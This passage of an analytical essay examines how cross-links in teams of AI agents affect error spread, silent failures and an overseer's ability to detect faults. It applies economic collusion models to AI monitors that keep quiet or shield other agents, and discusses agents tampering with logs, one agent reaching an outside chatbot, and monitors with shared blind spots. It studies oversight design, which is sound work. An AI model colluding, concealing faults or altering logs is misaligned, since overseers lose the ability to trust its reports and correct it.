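| Coordination failures | none possible | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

The third row estimates the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents did. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent failed on 53 per cent of tasks. Dividing each structure's average failure rate by the single agent's gives 1.18 for independent agents and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three structures. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3.

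*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 beside a theorem about failure rates. The theorem covers workers who err independently on separate parts of a task, where one uncaught error makes the whole task fail. If nine workers each err 5 per cent of the time, the task fails with probability 1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37, or 7.4 times one worker's error rate. If an orchestrator catches three errors in four, the probability falls to 1 − 0.9875⁹ = 0.11. Under these assumptions, the ratio of the task's failure rate to one worker's error rate cannot exceed the number of workers. The main experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues used at most four agents, so 17.2 cannot be such a ratio.

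The most relevant comparison for cross-links is between centralised and hybrid teams. The hybrid teams solved 1.1 percentage points fewer tasks, a difference well within chance, and took 60 per cent more turns. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, were about seven times as common in the hybrid teams. Rounding errors also accumulated more, apparently because agents passed them to each other.

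The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9 per cent, a centralised team 63.1 and a hybrid team 60.4. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, the single agent scored 56.8 per cent, the centralised team 28.2 and the hybrid team 34.6. The hybrid team's direct links seem to have offset some of the harm the orchestrator did there, but the single agent still did far better than either team.

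These results depend on the fixed budget. Every structure had the same amount of text, so agents that talked more had less left for the work. A developer willing to pay for extra messages might get better results from the hybrid. The main outcome was whether the team solved the task, so the study doesn't show whether anyone above the team could follow what it had done.

### A second route to the decision

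In *When Messages Go Wrong* (October 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of a single added link. They set up three teams of agents. The first was a chain of four: a planner, a worker, a verifier and an agent that made the final decision. The second was the same except for a direct link from the worker to the decision-maker. (They called it "Flat", but it is unlike the flat systems that Huang and colleagues tested.) The third had a supervisor who gave the worker a task and judged the result.

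The teams ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models and did 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. Zhou and colleagues interfered with the agents' messages but not with their reasoning. Some messages never arrived or came too late, and others arrived incomplete, altered or as old copies.

Across 15,882 faults, the team with the direct link succeeded 53.0 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent for the plain chain and 3.2 per cent for the supervisor's team. In matched runs, adding the link turned between 19 and 27 per cent of failures into successes, while changing the model did so for at most 4.5 per cent.

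The size of the gap depended heavily on where the faults occurred. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the worker's report on its way to the verifier. The direct link branched off before that point, so the decision-maker still received a clean copy. When the report to the verifier disappeared, the link raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. When the fault occurred before the worker had its evidence, the link changed the rate by less than 0.7 points, because both routes carried the same omission or error.

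In a smaller experiment, the team with the direct link succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault was on the route through the verifier, but failed in all 18 when the fault was on both routes. A cross-link from A1 to B2 can therefore repair a garbled summary by lead A, but if A1 itself has misread the date format, B2 receives the misreading by both routes.

### When a mistake grows

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an epidemic model of one false claim, which can show how far such a misreading might spread. In each round, an agent that holds the claim convinces each agent it writes to with probability β. An agent that has accepted the claim drops it with probability δ, whether by forgetting, checking or correcting itself. If an agent hears from several others that hold the claim, each message is a separate chance to be convinced.

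While few agents hold the claim, their number is multiplied each round by about 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the spectral radius, a number computed from the table of who writes to whom. Adding links raises ρ. The claim spreads if βρ is greater than δ and dies out if βρ is smaller.

The tree of thirteen agents has a spectral radius of 2.45, assuming messages run both ways on every link. Adding the five cross-links between workers raises it to 2.84, and adding the three links between leads instead raises it to 3.65. Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. In the tree, βρ is 0.245, which is below δ, so the claim dies out. With the links between workers, βρ is 0.284, and the claim dies out slowly. With the links between leads, βρ is 0.365, which is above δ, so the mistaken claim spreads. These links also did the most to relieve the orchestrator, and the rule of Dodds and colleagues would probably add them first.

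Using the model this way is flawed because each agent's chance of dropping the claim is fixed, no matter how many colleagues know it is false. Links in the model therefore spread mistakes but not corrections, so adding one can only make things worse.

When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to real teams, lateral links were associated with slightly less spread. By the end, 92.0 per cent of agents in a layered team without these links had accepted the false claim, compared with 82.3 per cent in a layered team with them. The fitted β was lower with the links (0.85 rather than 0.92) and δ was higher (0.020 rather than 0.005), as one would expect if some agents were correcting each other. But the model fitted the team with lateral links several times less closely, so the difference deserves only modest weight.

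The same fits seem to contradict the results on centralised teams. In a star-shaped team, where everything goes through a hub, the false claim reached every agent, and the fitted δ was zero. Kim, Gu and colleagues, however, found the least amplification in teams with an orchestrator. The most likely explanation is that their orchestrators compared the workers' results before using them. Because a hub passes what it receives to every agent at once, checking at the hub stops a mistake that would otherwise reach the whole team.

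### What the receiver does with a message

A cross-link carries corrections and mistakes in the same way. Suppose A1 tells B2 that the dates are in the new format, and B2 already has a view from lead B's instructions. If the two agree, B2 carries on, whether both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree, B2 has to choose one, and how it chooses determines whether an error is corrected or spread. B2 then writes its program accordingly and may tell C2, which faces the same choice.

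Suppose there are only two possible formats, and B2's own view and A1's message are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently. Both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, and they disagree 32 per cent of the time. If B2 settles disagreements by tossing a coin, its error rate is 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.20, the same as without the link. If B2 settles them by checking some dates in the file, and is right nine times in ten, the rate falls to 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.1 = 0.072.

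When a sender is less reliable, B2 has to settle disagreements more accurately to benefit from listening to it. If A1's messages are wrong 40 per cent of the time, the two disagree 44 per cent of the time, and A1 is wrong in most of those cases. B2 then has to settle about 73 per cent of disagreements correctly just to do as well as it would by ignoring A1.

Huang and colleagues showed that checking messages can undo much of the damage from errors without any change to the links between agents. In one of their linear systems, a coder whose messages contained errors lowered the score on programming problems from 76.2 to 40.9. Adding an instruction to each agent's profile to challenge the messages it received brought the score back up to 72.0. A separate inspector that read and corrected every message raised it from 40.9 to 67.7 on its own, and the two measures together raised it to 73.8. The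 agents could evidently have found many of the errors without the added instruction, but they had not been asked to look for them.

Agents can also check the wrong thing. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, agents noticed a bug in a program, but agents in all six systems accepted the faulty program when it included a comment saying the bug had been corrected. The models may do better today, but the example shows why a cross-link that lets B2 see A1's work is more useful than one that carries A1's description of it. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that when evidence was corrupted, going back to the source helped but sending another copy of the evidence did not. On the forum tasks, when a message had arrived with altered contents, a check that triggered a fresh look at the source raised success from 33.3 to 77.8 per cent, as high as with no fault.

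The order of messages matters because an agent that has already heard one answer reads the next one differently. Suppose each of nine workers would be wrong 20 per cent of the time working alone. If they speak in turn and each follows the first speaker, the team is also wrong 20 per cent of the time. If all nine write down an answer before reading anyone else's, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2 per cent of the time. Correlated errors would make this advantage much smaller. Even so, having B2 record its own view before it opens a message from A1 takes little extra work.

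Timing can also determine whether an error can still be corrected. In the website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues deleted a result before it reached the agents, while they were still looking things up. In 82 of 110 such runs with one of the models, the agents received a later table of results, and 74 of those 82 runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. A1 can fix the mistake in its note about dates with one message if it sends the correction before B2 writes its program, but the same correction may help very little after B2 has converted the customer records.

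Pressure to agree is harder to measure. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a 2026 position paper, argues that it gets worse as models improve. According to the paper, groups of large models reach almost total consensus and correct hardly any errors, while small models stay more independent. The order of messages still matters in larger models, and may matter more. The proposed reason is that better models give more persuasive explanations, so other agents defer to them more readily.

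This is plausible, but deferring to a better model is often sensible. If A1 is right 95 per cent of the time and B2 is right 80 per cent of the time, B2 should usually defer to A1 unless it can check the answer. Agents also agreed more in successful runs of the financial analysis and other tasks that Kim, Gu and colleagues studied. Contradictions made up 2.3 per cent of the agents' reasoning in a typical successful run and 8.1 per cent in a typical failure. But the agreement may not have caused the success, since easy tasks produce both.

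Surprisingly, adding errors sometimes improved performance. Huang and colleagues put mistakes into one debater's messages in a system with two debaters and a judge, and performance on one task rose by up to 12.1 per cent. Debaters that ran on the same model tended to repeat themselves, and an obvious mistake broke the cycle. In another system, an agent asked for a planted error to be corrected, and the program it got back also had an older, genuine error fixed. Beer wanted managers to value some of their firms' errors, and these results support him. The benefit depends on the error being obvious. Errors that broke the rules of the programming language did less harm than errors that looked like working code. In three systems, performance improved when the share of wrong lines in the affected messages rose from 40 to 60 per cent, because other agents then noticed the errors.

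### Failures that nobody notices

Most of these experiments measured whether the team got the right result, not whether an overseer could tell that something had gone wrong. Xie and colleagues counted how many agents held a false claim, but they knew in advance which claim was false. Zhou and colleagues came closest to the overseer's problem, because they also recorded whether a failure gave any immediate sign. They called a failure silent if the team neither rejected the message nor stopped after the fault.

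Failures caused by messages with missing parts were the most often silent, at 76.2 per cent. In one forum task, the worker's report lost three required pieces of evidence, but the verifier accepted it. The team's final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence did not support the answer. An overseer who compared only the answers would have passed the run.

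The direct link did little to reduce silent failures, those that gave no sign. In matched runs, the plain chain failed 94.6 per cent of the time, and 17.6 per cent of all its runs were silent failures. With the link, the team failed 32.1 per cent of the time, but 16.6 per cent of all runs were still silent failures. The link removed about four fifths of the failures that gave a sign. As a result, just over half of the remaining failures were silent, compared with fewer than one in five in the chain. An overseer who waits for an alarm will therefore miss a larger share of the linked team's failures, even though it fails less often.

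Even successful runs could contain hidden errors. In a smaller set of runs with incomplete or misattributed evidence, the team with the direct link succeeded every time, although in 97.2 per cent of those runs some agent had accepted evidence it should have rejected. The bad check did no damage because the decision-maker had a clean copy from the worker, but an overseer who saw only the final result would have had no reason to look for it.

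## When direct links between agents help or weaken the overseer

To find a faulty check behind a correct answer, an overseer needs reports from inside the team. In a tree, these reports all pass through the orchestrator, which may omit important details or fail altogether. A second route gives the overseer another account of the same work, which should help the overseer miss fewer faults. Whether it does depends on where that route ends and what the agents gain by keeping quiet.

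### A second report

Firms also lose information as it moves up the hierarchy. According to Mookherjee's *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009), the economist Oliver Williamson modelled this in 1967, citing psychology experiments in which people pass information from one to the next. Some of it disappears along the way, yet each person is satisfied that they have passed on everything important. Williamson's model assumed that each layer of management reduces the firm's output by a fixed share, but did not explain why. The cause matters to an overseer because a second route works well when intermediaries garble information, but may not help if they are hiding it.

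If lead A and the orchestrator each pass on nine reports in ten, the overseer hears of 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9) of the faults that worker A1 reports and misses 19 per cent. Adding even a poor second route, one that misses half of all faults, would halve the share missed to about 10 per cent, provided the two routes fail independently.

If their misses are not independent, the same two routes could both miss anywhere from none to 20 per cent of the faults. The overseer's miss rate depends on how many of the orchestrator's misses the second route catches. If it catches only a tenth of them, the overseer still misses 18 per cent of all faults. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated errors among the main ways teams of agents fail. A monitor (an agent that checks other agents' work) might miss only 30 per cent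 of all faults and still be useless as a second route, if that 30 per cent includes everything the orchestrator misses. The cruder route would be the better choice even though it misses half of all faults, because its misses are independent of the orchestrator's.

The second route also brings more false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pieces of work are faulty, and each route independently raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of the sound ones. With the orchestrator's reports alone, the overseer learns of 16 faults and has to check 49 false alarms. With both routes, the overseer learns of 18 faults and has to check about 96 false alarms. Finding two more faults is worth 47 more wasted checks if a fault could delete a company's customer records, but not if it would only misalign a column. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written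 for the Australian government, mentions oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. An overloaded overseer may start to ignore the second route and so lose its benefit.

### Where the link ends

If B2 learns of a fault through its cross-link with A1, its report still has to pass through lead B and the orchestrator to reach the overseer.

If B2 always reports, the figures above give a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 that the news reaches the orchestrator, since both leads would have to drop it for it to be lost. An orchestrator that judges the fault too trivial to mention will probably do so both times it hears of it. If we therefore count this as a single decision, the overseer hears of 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.1 per cent of the faults and misses 10.9 per cent. More cross-links of this kind could never bring the share missed below 10 per cent.

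A direct line from A1 to the overseer, such as Beer's algedonic alarm, cuts the share of missed faults from 19 to 9.5 per cent even if it works only half the time. Combining this line with the cross-link lowers the share to about 5.5 per cent.

It may be more useful to give B2 a direct line to the overseer as well. A1 cannot report a mistake it has not noticed. B2 may notice the mistake at once, because its program has to read A1's dates, and a cross-link that shows B2 the file makes this more likely. But that is of little use to the overseer if B2 can report only through an orchestrator that has already decided the dates are fine.

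The cross-link can also make B2 report fewer faults. Suppose B2 would have reported half of the faults that the orchestrator misses, but A1 first persuades B2 that two in five of the faults it would have reported are harmless. B2 then reports only 30 per cent of the faults that the orchestrator misses, and the overseer misses 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 per cent of all faults instead of 10. A1 may sincerely believe its explanation. A developer can avoid much of this by having B2 send its report before it discusses the faults with A1.

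Beer concedes that a multinode invites political manipulation. This is a problem for his argument, because a manipulator benefits from the same repetition that is supposed to make the group reliable. If three colleagues tell B2 that a file is safe to delete, B2 can't tell from their messages whether each of them checked it or A1 checked it and persuaded the other two.

An overseer outside the group is worse placed than B2, because the multinode delivers one joint decision, which does not show who persuaded whom. A strict chain of command also has politics, though. Lead A can embellish a report to please the orchestrator even without a cross-link. Beer held that hierarchies exist for logical reasons, but that in human terms they seem to be all about power and prestige, so people forget what they are for.

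### Tirole's supervisor

Economists have a more exact account of why a checker might keep quiet. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; journal article 1986) describes a hierarchy of three people. The principal wants some work done but cannot watch it being done. The worker, whom economists call the agent, chooses how much effort to put in. The supervisor does none of the work, but learns something about the worker's effort and reports it to the principal.

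In Tirole's example, the worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal can see only whether the pieces arrive. The supervisor checks a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the principal can see every payment in the firm, it can easily get honest reports by paying the supervisor the same wage whatever the report contains. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, so the worker's pay can safely depend on the report.

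Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the supervisor. A worker who loses money for every faulty piece will share the savings with a supervisor who reports fewer of them, and a supervisor on a fixed wage has no reason to refuse. Tying the supervisor's pay to the report does not help either, because the two can choose the report that earns them the most in total and split the money. In this example the supervisor becomes worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire one.

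This is a side agreement between supervised parties that the overseer did not set and may not see. Tirole acknowledged that the example was extreme. If the principal can observe something else that is correlated with quality, such as the number of customers who complain, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that and give the supervisor a reason to be strict.

He also looked for evidence that such agreements exist. The sociologist Michel Crozier had studied the French state tobacco monopoly and an accounting agency in Paris, and found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops, because they mostly sided with their workers. Engineers similarly protected the privileges of maintenance staff. These case studies don't measure how much information was lost, but they are a useful companion to Beer's stories. The same foreman could keep production going by talking to other foremen,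 as Beer's did, and keep bad news from the people above him, as Crozier's did.

### What a cross-link does to the price of silence

In Tirole's example, a favour keeps its full value when the worker passes it to the supervisor, but usually some value is lost. A worker who cannot hand over cash might take on some of the supervisor's paperwork, and the supervisor may value that help less than the worker minds giving it. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) traces the version of the model with such a loss to a later paper by Tirole (1992).

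Suppose hiding a fault is worth 10 to a worker, and the monitor's reward for reporting it is 6. If half the value of any favour is lost in transfer, the monitor gains only 5 even when the worker gives up the whole 10, so it reports the fault. Now suppose a cross-link lets the two arrange directly what each wants from the other, which cuts the loss to a fifth. The monitor can then gain 8 by staying silent, so it reports only if the reward exceeds 8. In general, if hiding the fault is worth W and a share λ of any favour is lost, the overseer has to offer more than (1 − λ)W for a report.

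The cross-link therefore means the overseer must offer a larger reward for honest reports, but the link may still be worth keeping. If the monitor finds a fault in one task out of ten, raising the reward from 6 to just over 8 adds about 0.2 per task on average. The overseer should keep the link if it saves the team more than that, for instance by preventing conflicts over date formats, and remove it if it saves less. The larger reward also gives the monitor more reason to invent faults, so the overseer should give it only for faults that somebody can confirm.

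The share of a favour's value lost in transfer may vary. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* derives the loss from the risk preferences of the people making the agreement, and finds that it changes with the stakes. An overseer who has seen small favours lose half their value therefore cannot assume that large ones will lose the same share.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to let the monitor agree in advance not to look. Suppose again that half of any favour is lost, that one task in ten has a fault, and that checking a task costs the monitor 0.2. A monitor that checks everything earns an average of 0.1 × 6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per task. Escaping the checks is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 per task to the worker, who can pass on 0.5 of it. Since 0.5 is more than 0.4, the monitor agrees not to look, even though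 it would have reported any fault it found.

If a check costs less than 0.1, the monitor earns more than 0.5 by checking and turns the offer down. This fits Bac and Kucuksenel's result that the principal can ignore agreements of this second kind when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. For a team of agents, it is a reason to give the monitor its own computing budget, because a monitor that shares a budget with the workers gives up something else each time it checks.

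### When agreements between workers help the principal

Other economists found that a principal can gain from letting supervised parties make agreements with each other, chiefly when they can observe each other better than the principal can. Tirole's work is therefore not a reason to forbid all such agreements.

*Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) models an architect and a builder working for a customer. The architect draws the plans first. The builder can tell from the plans whether the architect worked hard, but the architect never sees how hard the builder works. The customer sees neither one's effort and learns only whether the project succeeds. Wages cannot be negative, so the customer cannot fine either of them for a failure.

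An invented example shows what the customer can gain. Suppose the project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work hard, 0.4 if only one does and 0.1 if neither does, and hard work costs each of them 1. If the two are completely isolated, the customer must promise each of them 2.5 if the project succeeds. Working hard raises the chance of success by 0.4 if the other does too, so it raises each one's expected payment by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, just enough to cover the cost of the effort. The customer pays 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average.

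If the builder hires the architect instead, the builder promises the architect 1.25 on success for good plans and nothing for bad ones, which is enough because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The customer promises the builder 3.75 on success, of which the builder keeps 2.5 after paying the architect. The customer's average bill falls by a quarter, to 0.8 × 3.75 = 3, even though the customer never learns how good the plans were. Accepting bad plans to avoid paying the architect would cut the builder's average profit from 0.8 × 2.5 − 1 = 1 to 0.4 × 3.75 − 1 = 0.5.

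The customer could instead ask the builder for a report on the architect, and with an honest builder this would also cost 3. But if the builder's pay does not depend on the report, an architect who has drawn bad plans can offer a bribe, and the builder loses nothing by taking it. The builder knows the same thing about the plans under both schemes, but being in charge gives the builder a reason to act on it.

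This does not always work. If the architect's work is demanding and adds little to the chance of success, the builder may prefer to do without it. To prevent this, the customer has to promise the builder a large part of the project's value. Baliga and Sjöström found that in some of these cases the architect should hire the builder, so the outcome depends on who answers to whom as well as on whether the two are free to make agreements.

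They credited the general finding, that workers who monitor each other and collude can serve a principal better than isolated ones, to several earlier papers, including *Regulating Trade Among Agents* (1990) by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom and one by Hideshi Itoh. Itoh's related paper *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* (1990) set out when the finding holds. If workers cannot see each other's effort, agreements to insure one another never make the principal better off. If they can see it perfectly, agreements about effort can lower the principal's costs, for example when the workers' luck is independent, or when they work as a team and are similar enough.

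Suppose two workers' results depend partly on luck, and they want extra pay for bearing that risk. Each one's luck has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The principal can pay each worker partly by comparison with the other, which cancels out shared luck and leaves each bearing a variance of 1 − ρ² at best. Alternatively, the principal can let them split their pay. If they can see each other's effort, they can hold each other to working hard, and each bears a variance of (1 + ρ) ÷ 2. The two methods are equally good at ρ = ½. With independent luck, splitting halves the risk. At ρ = 0.8, splitting leaves each worker with a variance of 0.9 and comparison leaves 0.36, so the principal should keep the workers apart. If the workers can't see each other's effort, splitting the pay tempts each to slack off and rely on the other's work.

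In the team of thirteen agents, B2 is in the builder's position. It has to use A1's dates, so it finds out whether they are right as part of its own work. A developer could give B2 the power to reject the dates and judge B2 by whether the finished program reads real customer records correctly. The overseer would then not need to follow the conversation between A1 and B2. But this depends on success or failure eventually becoming public, which is the customer's one advantage in the model. A faulty migration may look successful for months, and until somebody notices, the overseer has nothing to judge B2 by.

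Baliga and Sjöström also considered keeping reports secret. If nobody can verify whether the builder informed on the architect, the architect cannot tell whether a bribe worked, so collusion becomes difficult. The customer could undermine this by privately persuading the builder to blame the architect, to save the architect's wage. An overseer of agents usually has no wage to save, so secret reports are more attractive here than in the building case. A1 should therefore be unable to read messages on a direct line from B2 to the overseer.

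### Agents that need no payment

In all these models, people want money and dislike effort. Language models do not need an income, and a developer does not have to compensate them for bad luck, so the benefit of sharing risk has no obvious counterpart in a team of agents. The nearest thing to a wage is the reward in training, a score that the developer's software uses to make some behaviour more likely. A developer can raise the score for a confirmed report from 8 to 80 without spending more money, although too high a score might produce a monitor that reports faults that do not exist. A habit learned in training also may not carry over to a task that looks quite different.

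The larger problem is that agents may keep quiet without a side payment. Suppose a developer rewards the whole team for finishing the migration. A finished job is worth 7 to the monitor, while reporting the fault earns it 6 and stops the job. The monitor stays silent, even though the worker has offered it nothing and no cross-link joins them. Cutting links would not help here and might give the overseer false confidence. The remedy is to reward the monitor for finding faults whether or not the job is finished.

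Correlated errors are a further difficulty because the overseer can't tell a monitor that shares A1's blind spot about a date format from one that is covering for A1. A larger reward might get a monitor to report an error it has been withholding, but it can't help the monitor detect an error it misses. For shared blind spots, the overseer needs a different model or a person. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent.

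Agreements between people also have to be enforced somehow. Baliga and Sjöström assumed that the architect and the builder could make binding contracts. Tirole thought that long relationships provided much of the enforcement, since each side can return a favour later or withhold it. He suggested that this is why organisations use outside consultants and civil servants who move from post to post. A developer can go much further and start a new monitor for every task, with no memory of past favours and no expectation of future ones. That should weaken any agreement that depends on an exchange, but it doesn't remove a shared aim, which each new copy of the monitor would have from the start.

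Tirole's model fits better when the agents belong to different organisations. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations place agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. In the second kind, no single organisation can control the whole system, and conflicting incentives cause new failures. A supplier's agent that offers a buyer's agent better terms in return for overlooking a late delivery closely resembles the worker in Tirole's model. Conflict can also arise when one organisation governs every agent. In 2025, Reid and colleagues listed cases where such agents each pursue a sensible objective but together produce a poor result. For example, lead A might protect branch A's completion rate because the developer measures it.

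### Reporting, excusing and shielding

Experiments by Goel, Huang, Zhou and their colleagues showed that AI checkers can be too lenient even when no favour is involved. The result closest to one agent excusing another came from Goel and colleagues, whose AI judges preferred models like themselves.

An overseer who relied on any of these checkers would have received an overly favourable report. But none of the three experiments tested whether an agent that had recognised a fault would report it or cover for a colleague, so they are evidence of leniency and carelessness but can't show how often agents shield one another in Tirole's sense. Reid and colleagues do list concealed coordination between agents as one way monitoring could fail.

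A developer could test for shielding by planting a fault in A1's work and giving B2 a private line to the overseer, after confirming that B2 can recognise such a fault when asked about it in isolation. The runs would vary whether A1 and B2 can talk first, whether they use the same model, and whether they are rewarded jointly. If B2 reports the fault less often only when it can talk to A1, the cross-link is the cause. If B2 reports just as rarely without the link but more often once it has a separate reward, the developer should change the reward and can leave the link alone.

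With 200 runs in each condition, a fall in reporting from 80 to 70 per cent would be about 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The test also needs runs in which A1 has made no mistake, because otherwise an agent that always reports would get a perfect score.

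## Who can audit the cross-links

A developer who plants a fault in A1's work knows where to look, but an auditor investigating a real failure may not know which agents were in contact, or even that a channel between them existed. In the customer records case, the auditor might try to establish whether A1 and B2 had a link, what route the news about the date format took, how B2 interpreted the message, and what happened to the records as a result. A company can have excellent evidence on one of these questions and none on another.

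### What a log restores

In a network like Beer's, nobody can list the links or retrace a message's route. An auditor can still judge the results, just as the observer who trained Beer's machine only needed to look at the bulbs. Meaning is harder to audit, because an auditor who finds a message can read it and still not know how much it influenced anyone.

Logging lets an auditor trace information back through the agents that passed it on. The software that delivers messages can give each one an identifier and record its sender, recipient, time and text, along with the identifiers of any earlier messages it passes on. Suppose A1's news reaches B2 through B1 and lead B, in messages 101, 102 and 103. The record of 103 points to 102, which points to 101, so an auditor can get from B2's mistake back to A1 in two steps. The log also shows which links agents have used.

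The pointers are fully reliable only when the software forwards a message unchanged. Usually an agent reads several messages and writes a new one, and the software can record only which messages the agent was given. If each agent was given three, tracing back four steps gives up to 3⁴ = 81 possible routes. A developer can ask the agents to state which message they relied on, but that part of the log is only as reliable as the agents.

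Agents might also interfere with the log. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) says that agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence and still seem fairly bad at hiding it. Rein cites one case in which an OpenAI agent used the internet's address system to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Logs help only if agents can't tamper with them, so Rein wants developers to protect the systems that record and display agents' activity as carefully as any other critical security system.

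A common protection is to store a short fingerprint with each record, computed from that record and the previous fingerprint. If an agent changes record 101, the fingerprints from 101 onwards no longer match. An agent that controls the whole log could recompute them all, so somebody else has to keep a copy of the latest one. Even then, the log covers only the channels that somebody thought to record, so an auditor can't use it to prove that the links it shows were the only ones.

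An auditor can measure how much A1's message affected B2 by running B2 again without it, provided the developer has saved B2's inputs, its files and the exact version of its model. Beer could not do this with managers, because people cannot be returned to an earlier state of mind. If B2 misreads the dates in 18 of 20 runs with the message and in 3 of 20 without it, the message made a large difference. The test takes many more runs when several messages point the same way. If any one of three warnings would have been enough, removing them one at a time changes nothing, and the auditor may have to try all eight combinations, or more than a million if there are twenty messages.

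### How much there is to read

A team of 100 agents has 99 links if it is arranged as a tree, and 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 if every agent can write to every other. If each link carries ten messages a day and a person needs half a minute to read one, reading every message in the tree takes a little over eight hours a day, about one person's full-time work. The fully linked team's messages would take about 412 hours a day, which would require more than fifty people. The real difference will usually be smaller, because agents with more links don't necessarily send more messages.

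An auditor who can't read every message can read a random sample. If each message has a 5 per cent chance of inspection, the auditor has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, chance of reading at least one of ten bad messages. With fifty bad messages, the chance is about 92 per cent. Sampling is therefore quite good at detecting repeated bad messages, but it would miss a lone one, such as an instruction to delete a table, 95 per cent of the time.

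These figures assume that the auditor recognises a bad message on reading it. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chances fall to 22 per cent for ten bad messages and 72 per cent for fifty.

Some messages are harmful only in combination. A message that the dates are in the new format is fine alone, and so is a message that the program reads the old format, but only someone who sees both will notice the problem. A 5 per cent sample has a 0.05², or one in 400, chance of including both. With ten such pairs, the chance of seeing at least one complete pair is only 2.5 per cent.

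Picking 5 per cent of the team's tasks and reading all the messages in each would work better here. If the ten pairs belong to ten different tasks, the chance of seeing at least one complete pair goes back up to 40 per cent. But if ten messages that are bad on their own all belong to the same task, sampling by task finds them only 5 per cent of the time. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of trouble to expect should probably sample both whole tasks and individual messages.

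Sampling also produces false alarms. In the fully linked team, a 5 per cent sample is 2,475 messages a day. If the auditor wrongly flags one sound message in a hundred, that makes about 25 false alarms a day. If ten of each day's messages were bad, the auditor would find, on average, one every two days. It therefore makes sense to read every message that leads to an action nobody can undo, such as deleting records, and to sample the rest. The agents also shouldn't be able to predict which messages the auditor will read.

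### Six possible auditors

The candidates differ in what they can see, how independent they are and whom they answer to.

| Auditor | What it can see | How independent it is | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Its own messages, and the log if the developer allows it | Hardly at all, since it planned the work | The overseer |
| Peer agents | Their own messages and the work they depend on | Not very, especially if they use the same model | Their lead agent |
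| Separate monitoring model | Anything the company gives it, possibly every message | Depends on the model and on who instructs it | The deploying company |
| Deploying company | Everything it records on its own systems | Has an interest in the work looking successful | Its customers, owners and the courts |
| Outside assessors | Whatever their agreement allows | Fairly independent if the company doesn't pay them | Their own organisation and the public |
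| Public authorities | Whatever the law lets them demand | Independent of the company | The government and the courts |

The auditors who know the most about a message tend to be the least independent. B2 may be the first to detect A1's mistake, but may also have helped cause it. The orchestrator has the plan and can detect when two agents that had no reason to communicate have exchanged 200 messages. But it can't check its own decisions, so it won't detect a plan that was wrong from the start.

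Only a monitoring model could realistically read all 49,500 messages a day in the fully linked team. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one frontier AI agent typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, based on AISI's tests of models before release. A monitor may also have the same blind spots as the agents it reads.

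The deploying company can measure how well a monitor catches bad messages by planting some in the log. If the monitor finds 40 of 50, it probably finds somewhere between 67 and 89 per cent of bad messages of that kind. The result doesn't apply to kinds of message that nobody thought to plant. The test would be more convincing if an outsider chose the messages, and the outsider could do this without reading much of the ordinary traffic.

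The company itself usually has the best access. According to *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026), the agent platforms that Microsoft and Amazon sell to businesses already include audit logs and controls on who may do what. But while a company wants to find faults that will cost it money, it may have less motive to look for those that only its customers would notice.

### What outside assessors may see

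Since October 2026, two leading developers have let outside assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic was first, bringing in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like" and makes METR responsible for publishing its own risk assessments. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff use company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

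The redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

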